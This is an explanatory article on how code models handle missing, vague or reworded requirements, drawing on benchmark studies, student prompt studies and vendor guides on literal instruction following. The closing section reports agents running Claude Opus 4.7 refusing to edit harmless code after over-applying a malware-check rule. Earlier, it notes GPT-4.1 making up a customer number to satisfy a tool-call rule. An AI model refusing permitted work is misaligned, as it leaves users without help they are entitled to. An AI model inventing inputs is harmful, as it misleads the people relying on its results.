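The vagueness result combines two edits, paraphrasing the description and renaming the function. Akli and colleagues also ran a version of HumanEval that paraphrased the description but kept the original function names. Based on their scores, paraphrasing accounts for 3.9 points of the 7.1-point drop and renaming for 3.2. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 7.3 points from the renaming and none from the paraphrase. Akli and colleagues suggest that a name like `intersperse` may help a model retrieve a solution it saw in training.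 The name also describes what the function should do, so making it vaguer removes information as well.

A deletion is hard to notice because the remaining text is still grammatical. In *Defective Task Descriptions*, Akli and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the three kinds of damage, and its most common error was confusing prompts that lacked a requirement with complete ones. When they ran it on 456 unaltered benchmark descriptions, it flagged 83. Reviewers inspected the 33 from MBPP and agreed that 24 were under-specified, so some of the prompts treated as complete in these experiments were already incomplete.

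### Why LiveCodeBench scores barely moved

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. HumanEval descriptions are short, averaging 231 characters. LiveCodeBench problems include a full description, a list of constraints, the input and output formats, and several sample inputs with their answers. These parts overlap, so a requirement deleted from one may still appear in another.

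One of their deletions removes the words "distinct positive" from a problem about "k-avoiding" arrays. The original defines these as arrays of distinct positive integers in which no two different elements add up to *k*, and asks for the smallest possible sum of such an array with *n* elements. Without those two words, five ones would satisfy the text for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4 and sum to 5, and negative numbers would make the sum as low as one likes. But the prompt still gives 18 as the answer for that case, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, the smallest sum of five distinct positive integers that don't include both 1 and 3. A reader who tries the sample can therefore work out what is missing.

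To see whether models use these other parts, Akli and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. On HumanEval, 60–86% of the attention fell on the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30–50% fell on the format section and the samples. This weakly supports the redundancy account. The measurement covers only the last layer and the last token of the prompt, and a high weight doesn't show that a token changed the answer. Akli and colleagues also measured attention on the original prompts, so the results can't show that models use the samples when a requirement is deleted. Deleting the requirement and the matching sample together would test that directly.

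HumanEval problems also include examples, which complicates this explanation. When GPT-5-mini changed "between every two consecutive elements" to "into the input list", the prompt still showed that inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. If examples restore lost requirements on LiveCodeBench, they should restore some on HumanEval too. They may do so, and the 11.8 points may come from requirements that the examples don't cover.

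The deleted text may also matter less on LiveCodeBench. Contest problems list limits on the size of the input, such as "1 ≤ *n* ≤ 100,000", which programmers use to judge how fast the program must be. Deleting such a limit doesn't change the right answer for any input, so it doesn't leave the prompt under-specified as deleting a sorting rule would. Akli and colleagues classify the deletions only where the program improved, and 36 of the 54 they list for Claude Sonnet 4 removed a limit on values or sizes. If the other LiveCodeBench deletions were similar, many removed nothing that a correct program needs, and the comparison with HumanEval is partly between different kinds of deletion.

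Low original scores explain less of the gap between LiveCodeBench and the other benchmarks. A model that solves a quarter of the problems has fewer points to lose than one that solves three quarters, but even relative to the original scores, deletion lowered results by 16% on HumanEval, 17% on MBPP and only 4% on LiveCodeBench. The low scores do hide a difference between models. GPT-5-mini, which solved the most LiveCodeBench problems, fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. It failed 105 problems it had solved before the deletions and solved 65 it had failed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur well under 1% of the time, so the deletions did some harm on LiveCodeBench too, at least for this model.

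Experiments that add detail also show that the kind of information matters. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on versions of the same tasks that ranged from minimal to very detailed. Explicit input and output specifications, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns helped the most.

Current agents also score much lower when a requirement is missing from the whole prompt. *FDE-Gym* (2026) lets agents question the people they are building a system for. The three leading models scored 0.73–0.82 when given the constraints, and withholding them lowered scores by 0.28 on the same 20 tasks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39). The agents could recover much of the missing information by asking, but they needed about twice as many questions or more.

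### Programs that improved

Because gains and losses can cancel out in pass@1, Akli and colleagues also counted flips. The table totals these flips across the ten models. The last column gives the paper's own figure, which is the average of the ten models' individual ratios.

| Change and benchmark | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Average ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, HumanEval | 47 | 240 | 0.20 |
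| Vagueness, HumanEval | 79 | 195 | 0.40 |
| Deletion, LiveCodeBench | 294 | 387 | 0.89 |
| Vagueness, LiveCodeBench | 411 | 430 | 0.99 |

On HumanEval, deleting a requirement broke five programs for each one it repaired. On LiveCodeBench, repairs and breakages were much closer in number, with an average ratio of 0.89 across models. StarCoder2-15B raised that average because deletion repaired twice as many of its programs as it broke. Dividing total repairs by total breakages gives 0.76, or about three repairs for every four breakages.

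The flips also show that individual LiveCodeBench results were far from stable. Deletion broke 15% of the LiveCodeBench programs that had passed, compared with 20% on HumanEval. The averages differ much more than these rates because LiveCodeBench had far more failed programs, about 8,000 across the ten models against 440 on HumanEval. Deletion repaired fewer than 4% of the LiveCodeBench failures, but this offset most of the losses on that benchmark.

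Akli and colleagues conclude that deleting a requirement has two opposing effects, one harmful and one helpful. But chance variation between runs also flips about as many results from fail to pass as from pass to fail, so a ratio near 1 can't show that any deletion helped.

### The road network

Their most detailed example comes from AtCoder, a contest website. Roads of known length connect cities, with exactly one route between any two. The task is to find the shortest journey that visits every city, starting and ending anywhere.

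en_translator's editorial for *E - Tree and Hamilton Path 2* proves the formula. A round trip must use every road at least twice, because each road is the only link between the cities on its two sides, and a traveller can manage it with exactly two crossings per road. The round trip is therefore twice the total length of the roads. A traveller who need not return saves the stretch from the last city back to the first. The most this can save is the longest path in the network, so the answer is twice the total minus the longest path.

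Suppose three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 start from a central city. Their total length is 9, and the longest path, along the roads of length 3 and 4, is 7. The answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. A route of that length starts at the far end of the road of length 3, goes to the centre, goes out and back along the road of length 2, and finishes along the road of length 4, for a total of 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 11.

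Given the original problem, Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path. With these numbers, that gives 2 × 9 − 4 = 14. GPT-5-mini then deleted one line, which limited the length of each road to 10⁹. Without that line, Claude Sonnet 4 searched for the longest path and passed the tests.

The deleted line does not affect the formula. Akli and colleagues think that its large bound, together with the words "Beware overflow" in one of the samples, led the model to a shortcut that works only when the roads form a star, meaning that all of them meet in one city. Two details count against this explanation. The three roads above form a star, but the shortcut gives the wrong answer for them, since it is right only when the longest path consists of a single road. Also, GPT-5-mini deleted only the bound, so the overflow warning was still there when the model succeeded.

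The example is also hard to explain with the redundancy account. The wrong program returned 14 for a sample whose correct answer, 11, was in the prompt, so the model didn't use information that would have revealed its mistake.

### Cues for memorised solutions

Akli and colleagues argue from such cases that a word, a variable name or a numeric bound can lead a model to a solution it memorised for a different problem, and that removing the cue makes the model reason from the problem itself.

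Akli and colleagues read the 54 LiveCodeBench programs by Claude Sonnet 4 that a deletion had repaired. In the largest group, 21 cases, they concluded that the model had misread the input format, which they attribute to constraint lines that resemble those on LeetCode. They concluded that the deleted text had suggested a wrong algorithm in 19 cases and had led the model into a faulty optimisation in 9. They found no causal link in four cases.

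They did the same for 52 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got right only after the task's vocabulary was made vaguer. In one problem, a person can exchange the currency of each country for that of the next, and must end up with as much of the last currency as possible. The model's first program worked backwards from the last country, so money gained early never moved down the chain, and it got 3 instead of 5. After "currency" became "resource" and "countries" became "entities", the new program worked forwards and got 5. Akli and colleagues explain this by saying that people naturally think of currency conversions in reverse. That may be right, but if the results had been reversed, one could as easily have said that "currency" suggests money passing from hand to hand and so favours working forwards. The people reading the programs knew which one had passed, and the paper reports no matching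 analysis of programs that became wrong.

There is better evidence that memorised solutions can override the text of a task. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) damaged 20 old LeetCode problems and 20 from March 2025 with typos, deleted words or truncation. At the three heaviest levels of damage, which left the prompts unreadable to humans, five models solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and never solved the new ones. Sendyka and colleagues also wrote a problem that resembles a famous old one, which asks for the combined median of two sorted arrays. Their version asks for the separate median of each array, and the arrays need not be sorted. All five models returned code for the famous problem.

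The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but it used a single prompt built to look like one of the best-known exercises on the internet. It doesn't show how often ordinary contest problems mislead models in the same way by accident. The publication dates in LiveCodeBench could help test whether memorised solutions to the same problems cause the errors. If they do, removing cues should help more with problems that predate a model's training data than with newer ones. Akli and colleagues pooled all 1,055 problems. Separating them by date would still miss cases in which a new problem leads a model to recall the solution to an older, similar one.

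Irrelevant text can also change a model's choice of algorithm. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) added short cues to 11 tasks that have several correct solutions. They measured how much the share of programs using a given algorithm differed between the two most different cues of the same type. The difference averaged 67 percentage points for cues with a relevant meaning, such as a request to save memory. For team names, project codes and colour themes, it averaged 26 points, with a median of zero. Chance inflates both figures, because they compare the most different cues and each cue had only five runs. Still, if a project code can change the algorithm, a new algorithm after a deletion is poor evidence that the deleted words had been a cue to use the original one.

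### How many improvements chance would produce

Akli and colleagues answer the objection about chance by pointing to agreement between models. Vaguer vocabulary repaired the programs of at least two models on 69 LiveCodeBench tasks, and deletion did so on 27. Repairs outnumbered breakages on these tasks by more than three to one, but that ratio means little because they selected the tasks for having at least two repairs. Their answer holds only if 69 and 27 are more tasks than coincidence would produce.

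Suppose the repairs fell on tasks at random. Vagueness produced 411 repairs over 1,054 tasks, an average of λ = 411/1054 = 0.39 per task. If every task is equally likely to receive each repair, the number of repairs per task follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of none is *e*^(−λ) and the chance of exactly one is λ*e*^(−λ), so the expected number of tasks with two or more is

$$1054\left[1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)\right] = 1054\left[1 - 0.677 \times 1.390\right] \approx 62$$

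For deletion, λ = 294/1054 = 0.28, and the same formula gives about 34. Chance would produce 62 and 34 such tasks, compared with the 69 and 27 that Akli and colleagues found. The formula assumes that one model can repair the same task twice, which can't happen in the experiment. Correcting for that lowers the expected numbers to about 58 and 31.

The assumption that repairs are evenly spread matters more, and it favours the cue explanation. A task that every model already solves can't be repaired, and a task far too hard for all of them almost never will be. Repairs therefore concentrate on tasks near the limit of what the models can solve, which makes two models more likely to share a repair by chance. Vagueness repaired 15 tasks for three or more models, against about 8 expected by chance. Uneven difficulty could explain that excess, but so could a few genuine cues. Deletion repaired 3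 tasks for three or more models, exactly the number expected by chance.

The selected tasks also broke unusually often. The 69 tasks had 50 breakages, or 0.72 per task, compared with 0.41 over the whole benchmark. The 27 tasks had 0.59 per task, compared with 0.37. If misleading text had been holding the models back, removing it should have caused fewer breakages on these tasks than elsewhere. Tasks that the models can only just solve would show more flips in both directions.

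The formatting changes serve as a rough control, because a misplaced bracket removes no bound and no misleading term. Akli and colleagues don't list the flips for these changes, but their test coverage table gives totals for all the flips they examined. Subtracting those for deletion and vagueness leaves 296 repairs and 338 breakages, a difference that matches the 0.4-point drop caused by formatting noise. Deletion produced 294 repairs, so on LiveCodeBench deleting a requirement repaired no more programs than typos and damaged brackets did. Vagueness repaired 411, but it also broke more programs than the formatting noise did, perhaps because it changes more of the text.

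Some of the flips might have occurred without any edit, because output can vary even at a temperature of 0. Narula and colleagues ran each of 5,674 combinations of task, cue and model about five times at that temperature through commercial interfaces, and 16.5% of the combinations produced more than one kind of algorithm. Their models included Claude Sonnet 4. That model and GPT-5-mini account for 119 of the 294 repairs after deletion.

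Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that small individual flips may reflect variation in the output. One of the rewriting rules they later found in all four of their searches replaces function names with neutral ones. This fits the idea that function names can mislead the models, but the searches, too, lacked a comparison with arbitrary edits.

A controlled test of the road-network case would need four prompts, each run a hundred times or so: the original, one without the bound, one with a different bound, and one that keeps the bound but omits a harmless phrase of similar length. If the bound triggers the wrong formula, that formula should be common in answers to the original prompt and the one missing the harmless phrase, but rare in answers to the one missing the bound. The prompt with a different bound would show whether the size of the number matters. For the whole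 benchmark, one could use five of the models to identify tasks where a deletion improves results, then check whether the same deletions help the other five models more than harmless edits do.

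## Prompts written by beginning programmers

A script or a language model can alter thousands of prompts, but the results won't necessarily contain the mistakes that learners make. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,749 prompts written by 80 university students who had finished one programming course. Most of these prompts failed, and researchers have since tried to find out whether the students used the wrong words or left out facts.

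### How the students wrote and revised

Babe and colleagues chose 48 problems similar to exercises in the students' courses, and each student attempted eight. The screen showed the first line of a Python function and at least three test cases, but no description in words, because students might have copied it. The student wrote a description, and the platform sent it with the function's first line to Codex (code-davinci-002), ran the resulting program and displayed any failed tests. The student could then revise the description or move on. Codex never received the tests, so the student had to describe any rule that appeared only in them.

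*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports the full experiment, which grew to 120 students. Only 24% of attempts produced a working program, although students eventually solved 57% of their problems. One student succeeded on the 32nd try. Students mostly revised their prompts by adding text. When a student succeeded after several attempts, the last prompt was on average nine words longer than the first. Students abandoned 340 problems, and on 70 of these Codex had kept returning the same wrong program despite their edits. Students who met a problem at the end of the session did no better on it than those who met it at the start.

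Codex sampled its output, so a prompt could fail by chance, which made it harder for students to learn from failure. Babe and colleagues later ran the prompts 200 times each on five other models. One prompt asked for every other letter of each word to be capitalised, starting with the first letter in words of odd length and the second in words of even length. It seems clear and had worked on the student's first try, but StarCoderBase generated at least seven functions from it that behaved differently from one another.

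### Swapping the words

StarCoderBase did better on prompts that contained "return" or "list". This correlation doesn't show that the words helped, because a student who knows the right term may also describe the task more fully. In *Substance Beats Style* (NAACL 2025), Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues changed only the terms in each prompt.

The researchers took each student's first and last prompt for every problem, 953 in all. Two teachers of introductory courses marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as lists, loops and returning a result. They then replaced all references to one concept with one alternative term, for 65 combinations of concept and term. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". The alternatives came from students' vocabulary and included standard and unconventional terms. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and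 GPT-4o mini generated 200 programs for each version, enough to keep chance differences small.

The table gives the change in pass rate, in percentage points, for prompts that originally contained the first word.

| Substitution | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "string" to "word" | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| "word" to "string" | +5 | +2 | +7 |
| "return" to "output" | −3 | −2 | −2 |
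| "return" to "print" | −19 | −21 | −48 |
| "print" to "return" | +7 | +6 | +23 |

Most substitutions changed scores by a few points. The large drops came from words that mean something else to a programmer, so those substitutions changed the task instead of paraphrasing it. A function that prints its answer shows it on the screen, while the tests check only what the function returns to the code that called it. Changing "list" to "set" lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 19 points, and a Python set discards order and duplicates.

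Lucchetti and colleagues conclude that replacing unconventional terms with standard ones produced no statistically reliable gains. But their appendix lists seven reliable gains for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models, including gains from "return", "list" and "typecast" (to convert a value from one type to another). With 65 tests per model, about three would look reliable by chance, but the result for "typecast" (p = 0.0003) is unlikely to be one of them. The analysis also appears to include prompts that already used the standard term, which would dilute any benefit to the others. Still, apart from "print", the gains are small; replacing "convert" with "typecast" raised GPT-4o mini's pass rate by 6 points.

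### Tracking the facts

For the second half of the study, Lucchetti and colleagues followed 290 sequences of prompts, each by one student working on one problem. They used the 33 problems on which at least five students had submitted more than once. For each problem, experienced teachers drew on successful student prompts and expert descriptions to list the facts, or "clues", that a description should contain. They noted which clues each student's first prompt included, and whether each revision added a clue, dropped one, reworded or expanded one, removed detail from one, or left the information unchanged.

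The researchers also grouped prompts by the outputs the resulting programs gave on the tests. Two prompts that led to the same wrong outputs counted as the same failure, even if they were worded differently. A student was in a cycle if a revised prompt led back to an earlier failure.

One problem asks for a grocery bill. Each item on the list has a name, a quantity and a price, and the function must add sales tax and round to two decimal places. The first test has six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, with 7% tax. The items cost 14.43, and 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401, so the expected answer is 15.44. The student labelled S23 made four attempts:

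1. The first prompt described the numbers beside each item as a price and a tax, and said to add them all together and then apply the sales tax. It contained six of the eight clues, but not the multiplication of price by quantity or the rounding. A program that followed it exactly would add 6, 0.99, 1, 1.49, 2 and 3.50 and return about 16.03.
2. The second changed "tax" to "taxes". The information was the same.
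3. The third explained that the prices and taxes were the last two parts of each list. This expanded a clue that was already there, and the student ended up back at an earlier failure.
4. The fourth finally said to multiply the amount purchased by the price. A program that followed it would return 15.4401, which still fails.

S23 gave up there, with only the rounding rule missing. Several other students reached the same failure and passed after adding a sentence about rounding, which they could not have conveyed by swapping in synonyms.

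Across all the problems, students' final prompts did much better when no clue was missing.

| Model | All clues present | At least one missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, during the experiment | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 46% |

The paper calls the last model GPT-4o in this comparison but GPT-4o mini everywhere else. The Codex figures are inflated because students stopped as soon as one program passed, so a prompt that succeeded by luck became the final one. The other models generated new programs from the same prompts, and the gap was still 36 to 41 points. Among the substitutions in the earlier table, only changing "return" to "print" on GPT-4o mini caused a larger drop.

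Students eventually succeeded in 30% of sequences with a cycle, compared with 72% of sequences without one. At least one clue was missing in 90% of the edits within cycles, and two thirds of those edits only reworded or trimmed what was already there. Students escaped a cycle in 44 sequences. They did so by adding a clue in 13, by adding detail to an existing clue in 20, and by making a trivial edit in only 7.

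This half of the study is weaker causal evidence than the substitutions because nobody assigned the clues at random. Students who remember every fact may also explain them better, and the teachers based their lists partly on prompts that had worked. But experiments that delete only one requirement from a prompt support the same explanation, at least on short tasks.

Lucchetti and colleagues overstate one result. They write that rephrasing without a new clue leads to success less than half the time, but their figure, 43%, is the share of successful edits that added no new clue. That is a large share for a kind of edit said to "hardly" help, though most of these edits did add detail to an existing clue. The two halves of the study also overlap, because "return not print" appears among the clues for one problem. The same mistake therefore counts as wording in one analysis and as information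 in the other.

### What the students blamed

The platform presented Codex as a cartoon cow called Charlie. When Nguyen and colleagues asked about problems, the most common complaint, with 91 mentions, was that Charlie did not understand the student. Within that group, 23 students said it had failed on good descriptions, and only four said they had forgotten the terminology. But 46 imagined that Charlie worked by looking up keywords, and 31 said their prompts had become more technical over the session. One of them admitted that there "wasn't really any evidence" for making the prompts more technical.

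Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, repeated the experiment with 67 students who had no programming experience. They used the same Codex model and gave each student four of the easier problems. The comparison below uses the first four problems that each of the earlier students attempted. To measure reliability, the researchers reran the prompts on StarCoder.

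| | One programming course | No experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved, out of four | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reliability of all prompts | 26% | 9% |
| Reliability of prompts that had succeeded | 62% | 42% |
| Submissions per problem | 2.75 | 3.5 |

In this study, 28 of the 67 participants raised wording as a problem. One wrote of "a formula or computer language that I needed to know". Several were surprised that they could not swap ordinary synonyms such as "group" and "set", and the measured effect of "set" supports their observation. But one task, counting the ampersands in a list, needed no jargon, and "Count the & symbols" gives the model nearly all the information it needs. On that task, their prompts were reliable 94% of the time, compared with 58% for students who had taken a course.

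The participants' explanations therefore match the measurements for a few technical words but not for most of the failures. A student who believes a description is complete has little reason to look for a missing fact and will try another phrasing instead. Sometimes the student is right, as with a complete prompt that included the instruction to add an entry's mass "if the key is a planet". The dictionary was itself named `planets`, and the model wrote `if key in planets`, which is true of every entry, including the Sun. The substitution experiment covered only students who had taken a course, so it can't show how badly vocabulary hurts people who haven't.

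### Novices with newer tools

These models are all old, with Codex dating from 2021 and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Slightly more recent evidence on omissions comes from *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 900 students in an introductory C course. The students could converse with the model instead of starting again with each prompt, but their most common mistake was still leaving out key details, such as the return type. When a program failed, they more often clarified their request than traced the code or examined the tests. However, the classes took place in 2024, and the model was again GPT-4o mini.

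Other recent work concerns "vibe coding", in which people build software by prompting and never look at the code. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day event at which 31 undergraduates, some from outside computing, formed nine teams and produced working demonstrations. This is a much better result than the failed attempts to describe a grocery bill, but a team at such an event can change its idea to suit what the model produces, whereas the StudentEval students had to match fixed tests.

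In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) gave 100 students fixed tasks that involved building small web applications using only prompts. Scores correlated with achievement in computer science (r = 0.39) and writing skill (r = 0.29), which separately account for about 15% and 8% of the variation. Knowledge of computing helped even though the students never saw any code, perhaps because they knew what to specify in their prompts.

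Experienced programmers also leave things out of their prompts. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), a language model rated the prompts of 15 professional developers as clear but tending to omit constraints and edge cases. People without training seem to have more trouble after the first prompt. In a survey reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers were less likely than novice or professional programmers to supply rich context, and more likely to report confusion when checking the result. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool. StudentEval's students didn't have to check the code themselves because the platform ran the tests for them. This helped considerably, since Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* that 32 beginners struggled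 to understand generated code.

None of these studies repeats the clue analysis with a current agent, and *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, reports no finding on how novices and experts differ. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) comes closest to testing a recent agent, with a small trial in July 2026. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 completed two of three tasks from descriptions the researchers wrote. It finished the third only after a researcher who knew the data spotted the problems and guided it through a fix in two more prompts, and a novice might not have known what to add.

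## Models trained to take instructions more literally: GPT-4.1 to Claude Opus 4.8

Students in StudentEval often wrote prompts that left out facts their programs needed. Whether such a prompt works depends partly on how freely the model fills in what the user left out, and training can change that. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described new models as reading instructions more literally than older ones. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' developer guides, which contain many examples but few measurements.

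### GPT-4.1 and three reminders

According to *Using GPT-4.1*, OpenAI trained the model, released in April 2025, to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which inferred the user's intent more freely. Prompts written for the older models may therefore fail, because some of them relied on unwritten rules. OpenAI says that adding one firm sentence about the desired behaviour is "almost always sufficient" to fix this.

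For coding agents, OpenAI recommends adding three instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The first tells the model to keep working until it has solved the problem. The second tells it to open files instead of guessing what they contain. The third, optional instruction tells it to plan before each use of a tool and reflect on the result. Adding all three raised GPT-4.1's score on an internal run of SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%".

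The gain isn't strong evidence of literal reading. It is what one would expect from a model that does only what its prompt states, since a human engineer fixing a bug would do the first two things unprompted. But OpenAI reports no score for an older model with and without the reminders, which might have helped GPT-4o just as much. The reminders also supply information that a bug report lacks. The first, for example, largely settles whether someone is waiting to answer the model's questions.

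The size of the gain is ambiguous too. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems with OpenAI's best prompt, which builds on the same reminders. Without them, the score was about 46% if "20%" is a relative increase, or about 35% if it means percentage points. The reminders added about 45 or about 100 solved problems out of the benchmark's 500, and chance is unlikely to explain either gain. Planning probably contributed only a small part, since OpenAI measured a gain of 4% from planning alone.

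Following instructions closely can do harm when a rule has no exceptions. If the prompt says the model must call a tool before responding to the user, the model may call one without the necessary details and make them up. For example, it might look up an invented customer number. OpenAI notes that other models do this too, and advises developers to add an exception telling the model to ask for missing information. When two rules conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one nearer the end of the prompt.

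GPT-5, released later in 2025, had more trouble with conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, because the model follows instructions better, it can also struggle with vague or contradictory ones, especially in files such as AGENTS.md. Emphatic instructions can cause problems too. A line such as "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" may have suited earlier models, but GPT-5 is thorough by default and may respond with far more tool calls than the task needs.

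OpenAI measured the effect of rewriting an old prompt that asks a model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. In the company's *Prompt Migration Guide*, GPT-4.1 lists the prompt's ambiguities and then rewrites it to remove them. On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 had agreed with human judges 74% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 77% of the time with the old prompt and 80% with the new one. On the second turn, GPT-4.1 agreed with them 72% of the time with either prompt. The sample was 200 conversations, so the three-point gain from the rewrite is about six judgements and could easily be chance. The old prompt still worked on the more literal model, slightly better than it had on GPT-4.

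### Suggesting changes or making them

Anthropic described a similar shift in its guide to the Claude 4 models of 2025. It had trained them for "more precise instruction following", so customers who wanted the "above and beyond" behavior of earlier models might now have to ask for it. For example, Anthropic advised anyone who wants a rich analytics dashboard to request as many relevant features as possible instead of writing only "Create an analytics dashboard".

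Another example is the request "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" The model sometimes only suggests changes, even if the user wanted it to make them. Anthropic recommends writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead.

Taken word for word, the original request is a question about ability, and the answer is yes. The model reads it less literally, as a request for suggestions, but not as a request to make the changes. The wording alone doesn't settle how literally to read the request, since someone preparing for a code review may want only suggestions, while someone fixing a slow page may want the edits. Unwanted edits are also harder to correct, because the user has to find and undo them, whereas a user who gets unwanted suggestions only has to send one more message.

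Anthropic therefore supplies two paragraphs to choose from for the system prompt. One makes the model implement changes by default and infer the most useful action when the intent is unclear, while the other stops it from changing anything until the user clearly asks. The example and both paragraphs still appear in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1. It is unclear how often the problem occurs, because Anthropic writes that the model "sometimes" only suggests changes but labels the example "Claude will only suggest".

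### From one item to the next

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it wrote that the model "takes the instructions literally". Earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely "or skipped parts entirely", so prompts written for them could now produce unexpected results. Both habits had hidden faults in prompts, because a model could infer what a badly worded instruction meant or skip a harmful one. For example, a developer may have written "always run every test" and never noticed the problem because the model often ignored it. A model that follows the instruction literally will run every test even after correcting a typo in a comment.

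According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another" and doesn't infer requests that the user never made. Suppose a developer asks for a page with lists of customers, suppliers and staff, and mentions in the sentence about customers that sorting should ignore capital letters. A colleague would probably sort all three lists that way, but a literal reader might do so only for customers and put a supplier called "adams" after "Zhang". Anthropic advises users to state the scope of an instruction, for example by asking for a format in "every section, not just the first one".

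Opus 4.8 reads instructions most literally at low effort. The effort setting trades the quality of the work against the number of tokens the model spends. At the low and medium levels, the model does only what the user asked for, possibly because working out an unstated purpose takes reasoning, which a low setting cuts. Anthropic recommends the second-highest level, xhigh, for most coding. Developers who follow that advice may see less literal reading than those who run the model at low effort to save money in an automated pipeline.

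In *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), published the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that the model handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6. This seems to conflict with the launch announcement, but both could be true. An agent can often resolve an ambiguous bug report by reading the code, while the code may give no sign of a wish the user didn't express. Claude Code also ran Opus 4.7 at xhigh effort by default. Even so, Anthropic advises users to put the intent, constraints, acceptance criteria and file locations in the first message, which is a lot of detail for a model that handles ambiguity well.

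### Bugs found but not reported

Anthropic's most detailed example concerns automated code review, in which a model searches code for bugs. Review prompts may contain phrases such as "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick". Opus 4.8 might investigate as thoroughly as an older model, find the minor bugs and then leave them out of its report. Two standard measures respond to this in opposite ways:

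$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real bugs reported}}{\text{real bugs in the code}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{real bugs reported}}{\text{all issues reported}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks for only the severe bugs in code that has 20 real bugs, 4 of them severe. The older model follows the prompt loosely, while the newer one follows it closely.

| | Older model | Newer model |
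| --- | --- | --- |
| Real bugs found | 12 | 16 |
| Real bugs reported | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms reported | 5 | 1 |
| Recall | 50% | 25% |
| Precision | 67% | 83% |

The newer model found more bugs, but its measured recall was half as high, so a team that looked only at recall would conclude that it had become worse at finding them. Anthropic calls such a drop "likely a harness effect" (the harness is the software and prompts around the model) and reports that Opus 4.8 has higher recall and precision than earlier models in internal tests.

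It is debatable whether the newer model has misread anything. If the team wanted only severe bugs, it got almost exactly that, and the fault lies in a measure that counts all 20. But a model that drops every low-severity bug because it was told "don't nitpick" has missed the purpose of the instruction. Most colleagues would leave out remarks about spacing and variable names but still mention a wrong total on a rarely used invoice.

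Anthropic recommends separating finding issues from filtering them. The model first reports every issue it finds, with its confidence and an estimate of severity, and a later step ranks and filters the list. A team that prefers a single step should replace words such as "important" with a concrete threshold, for example by asking for any bug that could make a test fail and excluding only points of style.

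Anthropic's guide gives no figures for the effect. A team could test the explanation by running both models on the same code with the old prompt and the new one, several times each. If Anthropic is right, the newer model should have lower recall than the older one with the old prompt and higher recall with the new one. Lower recall with both prompts would mean that the newer model is worse at the task.

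### Users' reports from April 2026

Complaints about Opus 4.7 began almost at once. On 17 April, Karo (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI products, noted that Reddit users found the consumer version of Claude worse at following instructions than it had been with Opus 4.6. A day later, Huryn (2026) wrote in *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7*, "4.6 guessed. 4.7 stopped guessing." Huryn thought old prompts mostly still worked and the new model was better at coding and structured work, but worse at following instructions in vague prompts.

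These reports fit Anthropic's description, because a user whose vague request used to produce the right result will feel that a more literal model follows instructions worse. But they are hard to interpret because on 16 April Anthropic also added an instruction to a system prompt to make answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction lowered coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Some of that week's complaints may have been about its effects.

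A more specific complaint comes from rentierdigital's blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* (23 April 2026 at the earliest), which reports that agents running Opus 4.7 refused to edit harmless code. The blogger blames a reminder that Claude Code attached to every file the model read. The reminder tells the model to check the file for malware and alert the user if it finds any. It ends with "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." A human reader understands that this applies only to malware. According to the blogger, Opus 4.7 applied it to every file because the condition was in the previous sentence.

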